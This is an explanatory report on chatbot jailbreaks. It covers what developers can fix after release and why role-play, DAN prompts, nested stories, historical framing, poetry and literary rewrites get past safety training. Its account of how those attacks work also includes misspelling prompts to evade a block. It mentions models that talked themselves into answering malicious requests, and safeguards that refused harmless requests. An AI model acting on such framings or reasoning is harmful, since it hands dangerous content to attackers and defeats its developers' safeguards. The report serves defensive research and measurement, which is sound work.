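# Responding to chatbot jailbreaks: quick patches, lasting fixes and fictional role-play attacks

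## What a jailbreak is and what can be changed after release

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce content or take actions that its safeguards should block. The word comes from phones and games consoles, whose owners "jailbreak" a device to remove limits the maker built into it. A chatbot user instead writes text that gets the model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly.

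Chatbots block harmful requests mainly through two safeguards, safety training and classifiers. Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads what the user writes, what the chatbot writes, or the chatbot's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and blocks what it classifies as harmful. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both combine the two so that an attack has to get past each of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts worked on a model with only safety training, and 4.4% worked once the company's first classifiers were added.

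### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days, which users could add to almost any request, whether about cyberattacks, weapons or sex. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a technique that Anthropic classed as narrow. It got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to point out a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

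Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how broadly the technique must work. CNAS uses the term for techniques that work on requests from potentially unrelated fields. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, requires only that a technique work on most questions within one such field, and treats universality as a matter of degree.

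A universal jailbreak can be much harder to find than one that works on only a few requests. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 participants who got an answer to the first question, four got answers to all eight, and those four spent an average of about 50 hours each. Even after seven answers, the last one took at least three more hours of work. It is therefore hard to judge how serious a reported jailbreak is without knowing how many requests it works on. People do still find universal jailbreaks, sometimes quickly. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

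### Why nobody can patch a model like a program

A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by adding a missing check, then run tests to confirm that the rest of the program behaves as before. A language model has no single place to make such a fix because its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. In the later stages of training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process can make the model tend to refuse questions about explosives, for example, without putting a rule against them anywhere in the weights.

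The model also has no separate channel for rules. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel explained on the German radio station Deutschlandfunk that a chatbot receives both the developer's instructions and the user's message as text, and has to weigh one against the other every time.

Safety training teaches a model from examples which prompts to refuse and which to answer, and the boundary it learns is only roughly right for prompts that fall between those examples. The learning can also be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. The models had learned to open with a refusal, but had learned much less about what to do once a reply had started differently. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), most training methods still had this limitation.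 An attacker can exploit such a weakness with any prompt that gets the reply to start without a refusal, so blocking one prompt would not fix it.

Moving the boundary to exclude one bad prompt also moves it for the harmless prompts nearby. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured this effect on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. With either of two existing defences that add protective wording to the prompt, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones (such as how to kill a stuck computer process), the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points, from 12% with no defence. The paper's own method, which combines two detectors, raised it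 by about 3 points, so the increase depends a good deal on how the defence is designed.

Some researchers do try to repair single failures by altering a model's internal activations. *PatchBench* (2026) collects prompts that have been shown to draw harmful help from a particular model, so that researchers can try to repair each failure and check whether the repair causes new problems on similar prompts. The need for a benchmark to measure the side effects of a single repair suggests how different this is from editing code. Anthropic also acknowledges in a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

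### What a developer can change, from fastest to slowest

A developer can still change many things after someone finds a jailbreak, because the model is part of a larger system that runs on the developer's servers.

The quickest measure is to restrict access without changing the model. The developer can suspend the account that used the jailbreak, limit a capability to customers whose identity it has checked or, at the extreme, cut off all users. Suspending an account stops that user completely, whatever technique he was using, but the technique still works just as well for anyone else who has it. The developer must also notice the misuse first, which is why Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, at some commercial cost, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains.

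A developer can next change the system prompt, the text it places ahead of every conversation. A new line there applies to all conversations in the product at once, and it can be added quickly. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users. This wasn't a jailbreak, but OpenAI used the same kinds of fixes. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. But as Wolfangel's point implies, the model weighs the new line along with the rest of the text, so a jailbreak can still sway the result. The change also doesn't reach products that customers build on the model with their own system prompts.

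Changing a classifier's threshold takes no training either. The classifier in effect scores each exchange for how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic sets this threshold low enough to also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the classifier may then work only for requests in this band, which are of little use to an attacker. Lowering the threshold blocks more of what the classifier already scores as somewhat suspicious, but it also produces more false positives. No sensible threshold blocks an attack that the classifier scores as innocent. Anthropic's testers found such attacks when they got a model to disguise its answer, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals harmless names,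 so that a classifier reading only the answer failed to detect the harm. Anthropic had to build a classifier that reads the question and answer together, which cut successful attempts by more than half but raised computing costs by 50% until it was redesigned.

A more involved fix is to retrain the classifier with examples of the new attack added to its training data. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says that making a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, though deployment sometimes takes days more. It expects to finish many repairs of this kind within one to ten days. Carefully revising what the classifier blocks takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work on a classifier that had been blocking almost all biology. Staff rewrote its rules, consulted experts, produced new training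 data, retrained the classifier and checked it. Afterwards, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. A retrained classifier can catch attacks that resemble its new examples, including ones nobody has tried yet, but it cannot change what the chatbot would write if an attack got past it. Anthropic also expects that some attacks will get around such defences entirely and require different ones, which would take weeks to months.

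Only retraining changes what the model itself is disposed to say. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the wording of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same. The researchers therefore paired 100 plainly harmful requests with jailbroken versions of the same requests and trained the model to respond to each disguised version as it did to the plain one. A fix made this way also stays in the model when it is used without a classifier. But retraining affects everything the model does, so it can cause unintended problems, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI's early assessment was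 that together the changes had weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

One shortcut is to go back to the previous version of the model, as OpenAI did on the Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. This works when the fault is new, but an old family of attacks such as role-play will often work on the previous version too.

### Models that people have already downloaded

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Users then don't need an account, and they can choose the system prompt and leave out the classifier. The developer may publish a better-trained version, but the old file still works, and users don't have to replace it.

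The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore calls such releases irreversible. A user can also train the downloaded model further until it stops refusing, which makes a clever prompt unnecessary. OpenAI wrote that once its open-weight gpt-oss models are released, it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Measures that can still help must be taken before release or outside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research on making models reliably unlearn dangerous capabilities and on tracing harmful models already in circulation. Otherwise, only the operator of a hosted model can really respond to a jailbreak after release.

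### Why a low success rate is not safety

Whichever layer the developer changes, the usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that obtain the forbidden content. These rates can mislead when compared across tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some tests count single attempts, while others make many attempts per request and count the request as broken if any attempt works. Comparing the two rates is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

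A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeatedly sent models undisguised harmful requests. When any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the success rate was 100%. It fell to 50% when another language model graded the content of the replies, and to 42% in an informal check by hand. Even 42% is worrying, since the attack only repeated the request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer next time.

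The arithmetic of repetition is worth doing once. Suppose an attack works once in 100 tries and the tries are independent. The chance that a single try fails is 0.99, and the chance that all of 100 tries fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If a defence lets through one attempt in 100 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries gets through at least once about 63% of the time. With 10 tries the chance is just under 10%, and with 300 it is about 95%. A defence ten times better, which lets through one attempt in 1,000, lowers the chance over 100 tries to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries still has a 63% chance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given 10 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally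 promising, each would have about a 7% chance of success.

In practice, the chance of success varies between requests. A 1% success rate may be an average over 100 different requests, one of which always gets through while the other 99 never do, in which case repeating the same attack gains nothing. Most cases fall between this extreme and a fixed chance per try. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which the average success rate kept rising with the number of attempts, but more slowly (following a power law) than it would with a single fixed chance per try. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises the odds of later tries. However, 100 tries from one account give the developer 100 chances to notice the attack and take action against the account.

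The false positive rate can also mislead. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, but most of that traffic presumably didn't resemble harmful requests. Biologists and security engineers routinely ask questions that do, so they will be refused far more often than the average suggests.

A developer that learns of a jailbreak has to decide how much to do immediately and how much to do properly later. Attempts to use the jailbreak add up for as long as it works, which is a reason to act within hours. But most measures available that quickly leave the weakness in the model or block harmless users along with the attacker. Deeper fixes take longer and can break something else.

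## How fiction and role-play get past safety training

How extensive a fix needs to be depends on why the attack works. Role-play prompts present a forbidden request as part of a story, a game or the speech of an assumed character. Users were sharing such prompts less than six weeks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Developers then retrained their models many times, partly to stop these prompts, but researchers were still getting past safety training with more elaborate ones in 2026.

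### Two explanations from 2023

Most later work starts from two explanations in *Jailbroken* (2023) by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. Both follow from how developers train chatbots. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

One explanation is that the model has competing objectives. A prompt can make refusal conflict with what the model learned in pretraining or instruction training, and that learning can outweigh its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). One attack told the model to open its reply with an eager phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely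 comes after such an opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests under this attack, but only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. Another attack banned the wording that refusals normally use. It worked on 25% of requests, while a version with the rules reversed worked on none. Extra text alone therefore had little effect, and the attacks depended on making refusal conflict with the model's other training.

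The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in an unusual form without having learned to refuse them. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had picked up enough Base64 to answer about a third of the encoded requests. The older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked this weakness because it mostly failed to understand them.

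Wei and colleagues argued that bigger models would fix neither problem. More capable models can process more forms of text, so safety training has more to cover. The conflict between objectives is part of the training method itself. The method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 builds, penalises the model for moving far from its pretrained version even while training it to refuse.

They could confirm this only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how their models work internally. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations "a prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

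### Which explanation fits role-play

Competing objectives explain role-play attacks well. When a user asks a chatbot to play a character, following the instruction includes staying in character, and a refusal breaks character. A refusal is also unlikely text, since characters in stories rarely cite a company's content policy. Wei and colleagues explain "Do Anything Now" (DAN) this way, pointing to the prompt's dense instructions on how the character behaves and its request for replies that open with the character's name.

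If this is right, the same character should be more effective when the instruction to play it carries more weight. One of the paper's results suggests that it is. GPT-4 refused every request when one persona prompt was in the user's message, but answered 53% of them when the persona was in the system prompt, where a developer's instructions normally go.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, using four open-weight models small enough to run on a single machine. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put role-play text around both. This text cut the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99%, depending on the model, to 0–10%. For three of the four models, they also removed a short default system prompt when they added the role-play text, which may explain some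 of the drop.

A separate set of runs held the system prompt fixed and split the role-play text into three parts: a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Adding the closing instructions to a scenario raised the share of harmful answers by 54 percentage points, and adding a scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12 points. The persona, the most conspicuous part of a role-play prompt, therefore contributed least once the other two were present, while the plain instructions about what to write contributed a great deal, which is roughly what we would expect from competing objectives.

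The researchers also looked inside the models. They took the average activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones, which gives a direction that separates the two. Call this difference $r$ when the requests stand alone and $\delta$ when role-play text surrounds them. The score

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

is close to 1 if the separation is about as strong along that direction as it was without the role-play, and close to 0 if little of it is left. Where the role-play had removed a refusal, the score in the models' later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request itself. Just before the reply began, it was 0.09 to 0.14. Where the model still refused despite the role-play, the score at that second point was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

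Most of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survived in these models, so the story did not disguise what the user wanted. But the difference had faded by the point where the model starts its answer. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at that point to restore it, the refusals returned, and in the best settings they returned for every request. This shows that activations at that point influence refusal rather than merely correlate with it. The finding is consistent with earlier evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply.

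Still, this doesn't rule out mismatched generalization. Perhaps the models never learned to connect harm with refusal in this kind of text because safety training included too little of it. The role-play texts were also rather sober (academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study), and a large commercial model may behave differently.

There is separate evidence that the coverage of safety training matters. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. When they tried AIM, a popular role-play prompt, on 317 further harmful requests, it worked on 86% with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. The paper says that all role-play attacks failed on Claude, though its table gives one of them a 9% success rate on a smaller set of requests. If role-play attacks depended only on a conflict between the model's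 objectives, training on extra examples should have helped less.

But Claude also refused a harmless control request when it came in the same role-play frames. It seems to have learned to refuse the frames regardless of the request. Other attacks still worked. For each of the 32 requests in the smaller set, at least one of the 28 methods the researchers counted got an answer.

### What each variant hides

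Role-play framings differ in which sign of harm they weaken. The simplest asks the model to adopt a persona. The request stays explicit, but the frame obscures who is answering, because the model produces the harmful text as the words of a character supposedly exempt from the developer's rules. Some versions ask for two replies to every question, an ordinary one and one from a character who always does the opposite, so the model can refuse and comply in the same message.

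A story or screenplay hides the purpose that a direct question about how to commit a crime would reveal, because thousands of honest writers also ask for scenes about criminals. The form of the task matters too, since an unfinished scene prompts the model to write an ending. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested three-panel comics whose last panel the model had to fill in. In some settings, text-only versions worked at least as well as the comics, so the drawings were not essential. However, the study could not separate the effect of the story from the effects of the persona and the unfinished panel.

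Some attacks nest stories within stories, for example by having the request come from a character whom another character invented. This hides the link between the request and the real user. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may treat their policies as not applying inside virtual settings, and every added layer moves the request further inside one. A 2025 security advisory covered a nested attack nicknamed "Inception".

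A historical setting hides how useful the information still is today. A question about how people used to make a drug looks like a history question, but the chemistry hasn't changed. Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that putting a question in the past tense used to be enough to get an answer.

A long scene can escalate from harmless to harmful in steps so small that a safeguard judging each message separately may find nothing to block. The story also gives the model a growing record of its own replies to stay consistent with. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that long narratives gradually shifted models' emotional framing and moral positions without at first producing openly malicious text, and that ordinary safety tests had difficulty detecting the shift. This is better evidence for the gradual mechanism than for how much usable harm it leads to, because a change in moral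 tone is still some way from dangerous instructions.

Poetic jailbreaks are closely related to fiction and role-play but need no character or plot. Verse and metaphor replace the usual wording of harmful requests, which is the wording most common in the data used for safety training and classifiers. Mismatched generalization therefore explains these jailbreaks better than competing objectives do.

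The user doesn't always have to supply the fiction. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after extra training on harmless reasoning problems, some models justified answering malicious requests, instead of refusing them, by reasoning that the request might be for education or a fictional scenario.

### "Do Anything Now" and the prompts of 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest early study of role-play prompts, covers models that are now outdated, but it recorded how users and developers responded to each other over a whole year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. The users who posted them identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Three people labelled a sample of 400 by hand as a check, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

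Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% shared only once. But 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active one posted 36 over 250 days.

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers grouped them by wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policy excluded, and tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 69% on average with one, and nearly 100% with the best one. The 41% is high because the topics included legal advice and political lobbying, which the model usually helped with anyway. The contrast is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where it answered 5% without a jailbreak, 52% on average with one, and 100% with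 the best one. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days.

A prompt can stay online after it has stopped working, so those 240 days may overstate how long it was usable. Rerunning the prompts on later versions of GPT-3.5 gives a better indication. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. Publicly posted jailbreaks therefore remained almost as effective after at least one update of the model, then lost most of their effectiveness at some point in the next five months.

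Shen and colleagues found the first prompt in their basic DAN group on 8 January 2023. These prompts told ChatGPT to become a character without rules and repeated that the rules didn't apply. One widely copied version was a game in which the character lost points for every refusal. A month later, users were sharing a more advanced group of prompts that combined the persona with a supposed developer mode, instructions to ignore earlier instructions, and a requirement to always answer. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the basic group.

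Jailbreak prompts in general were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT with stronger protections. The timing suggests that users responded to each round of blocking with more elaborate prompts, although the researchers found no reliable link between a prompt's length and its success. The basic DAN group stopped spreading after October 2023, and the researchers thought continued patching might be the reason. By then other groups had appeared, including ones built on invented worlds and on answers in narrative form. To avoid provoking a patch, some Discord users asked one another not to post certain prompts in public, and one group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

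The November block worked against typical jailbreak prompts, but it did not make GPT-3.5 stricter about the forbidden questions themselves. The model still answered about 42% of them when asked plainly, and it now answered fewer when a typical jailbreak was added. It even refused to add one and one if the sum came inside an old jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts.

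OpenAI's block stopped most of the known jailbreak prompts but left the underlying weakness in place, so rewording could get around it. When the researchers misspelled 5% of the words, the average success rate went from 10% back up to 39%. The best prompt's rate rose from 48% to 78%, and to 86% with 10% of the words misspelled. It usually took fewer than ten tries to beat the original wording. Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

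The original wording has kept getting less effective, but its success rate can still be high for a text that anyone can copy. In tests on four newer models, *ForgeDAN* (2025) found that handwritten DAN prompts succeeded between 4% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

### "Time Bandit"

In December 2024, OpenAI learned of a jailbreak, reported by Dave Kuszmar, that used history instead of a rebellious character. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) made the name "Time Bandit" public on 30 January. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports of software flaws and publishes advisories about them.

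In this attack, the user set the conversation in a past period and gradually moved towards a forbidden subject, while ChatGPT kept treating the questions as belonging to that period. According to the advisory, this worked because the model mixed up which period it was answering for. If a message dropped the historical setting, ChatGPT classified it as malicious and removed it. The attack also worked through ChatGPT's web search.

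CERT/CC repeated the attack several times. Each time, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt with a notice that it violated the usage policy, then answered it anyway. One part of the system had detected the problem, but another part still produced an answer. Chowdhury and colleagues later measured something similar inside single models, where a sign of harm was present but had too little influence on the reply.

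OpenAI had mitigated the weakness by the time the advisory appeared, about six weeks after the company was notified. The case shows that the attack was repeatable on the main ChatGPT model of the day, but not how reliable it was, because CERT/CC published no success rate.

### Adversarial poetry

Late in 2025, researchers at the Italian group Icaro Lab tested a much simpler change of form, poetry, on 25 models from nine companies. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems in English or Italian and sent each poem once to each model, without follow-up messages or changes to suit particular models. On average, 62% of the poems got a harmful answer.

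The twenty hand-picked poems may have been unusually effective, so the researchers also had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, in verse without changing what they asked for. The average success rate was 8% for the original requests and 43% for the verse. This comparison is more informative because it uses the same requests in both forms and nobody chose the poems for their effect.

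| Model | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 requests in prose | The same 1,200 in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 95% | 8% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5% | 43% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The averages include large differences between companies. Verse made DeepSeek's models about seven times as likely to give a harmful answer and hardly affected Anthropic's. Differences in the companies' training or filtering mattered a great deal, so language models don't inevitably have this weakness.

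In the GPT-5 family, smaller models refused more often than larger ones. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not interpret the metaphors well enough to find the request in them, or may refuse whenever a text looks strange. If the first explanation is right, some of this apparent safety comes only from a lack of skill, as it did with GPT-3.5 and Base64.

Three of the 25 tested models also judged all the answers, and people checked a sample. Any compliant engagement with a harmful request counted as a success, so some successes may have been of little practical use to an attacker. The researchers used the companies' default settings and didn't test additional filters. They also didn't determine whether metre, metaphor or the small story in many of the poems made the attacks succeed. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) points out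 that the poetry study was a preprint without peer review.

Wei and colleagues had already included an attack based on poems in 2023, which got answers to 12% of their requests from both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The two tests differ too much to treat 12% and 62% as a trend, but poetry had been on a published list of weaknesses for more than two years.

### Does "it's for my novel" still work?

In July 2026, Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that it now hardly works for a user to admit that bomb-making instructions are forbidden but say he needs them for a novel. This is a journalist's observation, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the user still makes the forbidden request in plain language, and developers have had years to collect examples of this excuse.

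In tests from 2026, models consistently handled the familiar forms well. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found almost no violations by most leading models when nobody tried to trick them. Under jailbreaks of various kinds (not only role-play), violation rates stayed negligible for the Claude models but rose from 0.3% to 11% for Qwen3-Max and from 12% to 45% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Harmful requests succeed much more often when they are rewritten in a different style. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful tasks from AILuminate in several literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 models. The original tasks succeeded 3.8% of the time, while the rewritten ones succeeded 37% to 65% of the time, depending on the style.

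*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* is closer to role-play, because it puts the request into a short science-fiction story and presents the task as literary analysis. Bisconti and colleagues report an average success rate of 71% across 26 models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest at about a third and Qwen3-Max among the highest at 94%. Haiku had complied with only 10% of the handwritten poems. The stories succeeded 35% to 57% of the time on OpenAI's models, some of which had resisted nearly all the poems. A model's resistance to one literary form predicted its resistance to the other poorly, as one would expect if safety training had covered particular forms without teaching a general rule.

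One of the paper's tables presents the 71% as the result for the ten best-performing prompts, although the study used 40. The stories already contained harmful material, which the models extracted and expanded, so a "success" may have given the attacker less than a full answer to a direct question would. The success rate was 52% for weapons of mass destruction and 95% for manipulation, a gap the researchers attribute partly to heavier safety training on weapons. Icaro Lab ran all three studies of literary style, using similar methods and many of the same models, so they aren't three independent confirmations. All the named models in the poetry and tales studies date from 2025 or earlier.

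The recent evidence is thinner for nested fiction and long conversations. None of these studies isolates the effect of nesting, and the literary attacks all use a single message. "Time Bandit" shows that a gradual approach worked on ChatGPT at the start of 2025, and *Bad company corrupts good morals* shows that long stories still shift models' behaviour in 2026, but neither shows how often current chatbots give dangerous instructions in response to these methods.

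Evidence also suggests that a role doesn't simply replace the model's own tendencies. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in 40 interactive stories. At every decision, the researchers removed the character description and checked what the model would choose without it. The choice was usually the same. When it differed, the model was usually more cautious than its character, and in about one choice in six it held back where the character would have pressed on. These were ordinary stories and nobody was trying to extract anything, but the results suggest that a persona alone does little to change a model's behavior. Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment with the separate parts of a prompt also suggests this.

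Wolfangel is therefore probably right about the bare excuse on the leading commercial chatbots, but fiction as such has not stopped working. In the small open-weight models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, role-play text removed nearly all refusals even though the harmful request was stated plainly. In studies from early 2026, new literary forms still got past the safety training of larger models at high rates.

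### Why developers can't ban the frame

A developer could stop nearly all of these attacks by having its model refuse to write fiction or play characters, but it would lose many of its users. People use chatbots to draft novels, run games and rehearse difficult conversations, and developers want their models to be good at this. *PersonaArena* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models play characters. In one scene, a mother brings her daughter tea in the garden and gently asks what she is trying to suppress, and the benchmark compares how different models answer as the daughter. To score well, a model must take the role seriously and stay in it, and a role-play jailbreak requires the same thing.

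A filter that looks for a fictional frame would have difficulty telling jailbreaks from harmless role-play. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of those ordinary prompts asked ChatGPT to play a harmless character. The researchers concluded that it would be hard to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts by meaning alone.

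Repairs to the model can also make it refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3 resisted harmful role-play but refused a harmless request in the same setting. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited activations to cancel the effect of a fictional scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. Training the model to respond to the underlying request may work better than these edits, which pushed the model toward refusing both harmful and harmless requests.

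Safety training may already make models worse at some kinds of fiction. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) describes research in which models played virtuous characters most faithfully and became steadily less convincing as the characters became more villainous. Novelists therefore get less help with a frightening murderer than with a virtuous character. The original researchers attributed the pattern to safety training, but *The Storyteller in the Model* suggests it could instead arise because kind and cooperative stories are more common in the text that models learn from.

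A safeguard has to judge whether the text would be dangerous outside the story. A thriller can show a character building a bomb without giving quantities that work, and a reader will hardly miss them. Many cases are less clear, because realistic detail helps make fiction good, and a scene can become more accurate one sentence at a time until someone could follow it as instructions. No obvious point in that process separates legitimate research for a novel from an attack.

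Attackers can also combine framings. In Wei and colleagues' tests, several simple tricks that each worked on GPT-4 about a third of the time or less succeeded 94% of the time when combined with a few others. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) pursues the same idea, that a model may resist techniques one at a time but fail when they are combined, because its safety training never included the mixture. A developer can add every known framing to the training data and still cover only a small part of the possible mixtures. Bisconti and colleagues think pattern-matching defences will probably never exhaust the supply of literary and cultural frames, so developers will keep meeting versions they have not trained on.

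## How a developer learns of a new jailbreak

New jailbreak framings keep appearing. A developer may notice one in its own traffic, or someone outside the company may report it or post it in public. Each of these channels misses some attacks, so a developer needs several.

### Monitoring live traffic

Monitoring can catch attacks that people use, including those nobody would report. A detector scans conversations, and staff look at the ones it flags. Because harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and a detector catches every attempt but also flags 0.1% of harmless messages. In a million messages, it flags all 100 attempts and about 1,000 harmless messages, so roughly ten of every eleven alarms are false. If it flagged 1% of harmless messages, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.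 The developer therefore has to set a very high threshold for flagging messages, but the detector then misses more attacks, and a new jailbreak can spread without the developer noticing.

Detectors also get worse as attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Some 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to track how popular each of 76 prompts was over time. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals, and added a harmful question to each. About 900 more jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, and the harmless prompts came from WildChat,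 a log of real conversations with a chatbot.

The researchers then trained a small language model on the first month of data to recognise jailbreaks, and tested it unchanged on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. As users replaced blocked prompts with new ones, the attacks looked less like the examples the detector had learned from.

Weekly retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. The current detector labelled each week's new prompts, and the researchers trained its replacement on those labels as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Having people label every prompt each week gave the same 99.7%. The method worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, so each week's detector still labelled almost all of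 the next week's attacks correctly.

A detector that retrains on its own labels must be fairly accurate from the start, however, because its early mistakes become part of its training data. When the researchers labelled only the first week by hand instead of the first month, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when people supplied the labels. With monthly retraining it caught 95.6%, almost the same as with no retraining.

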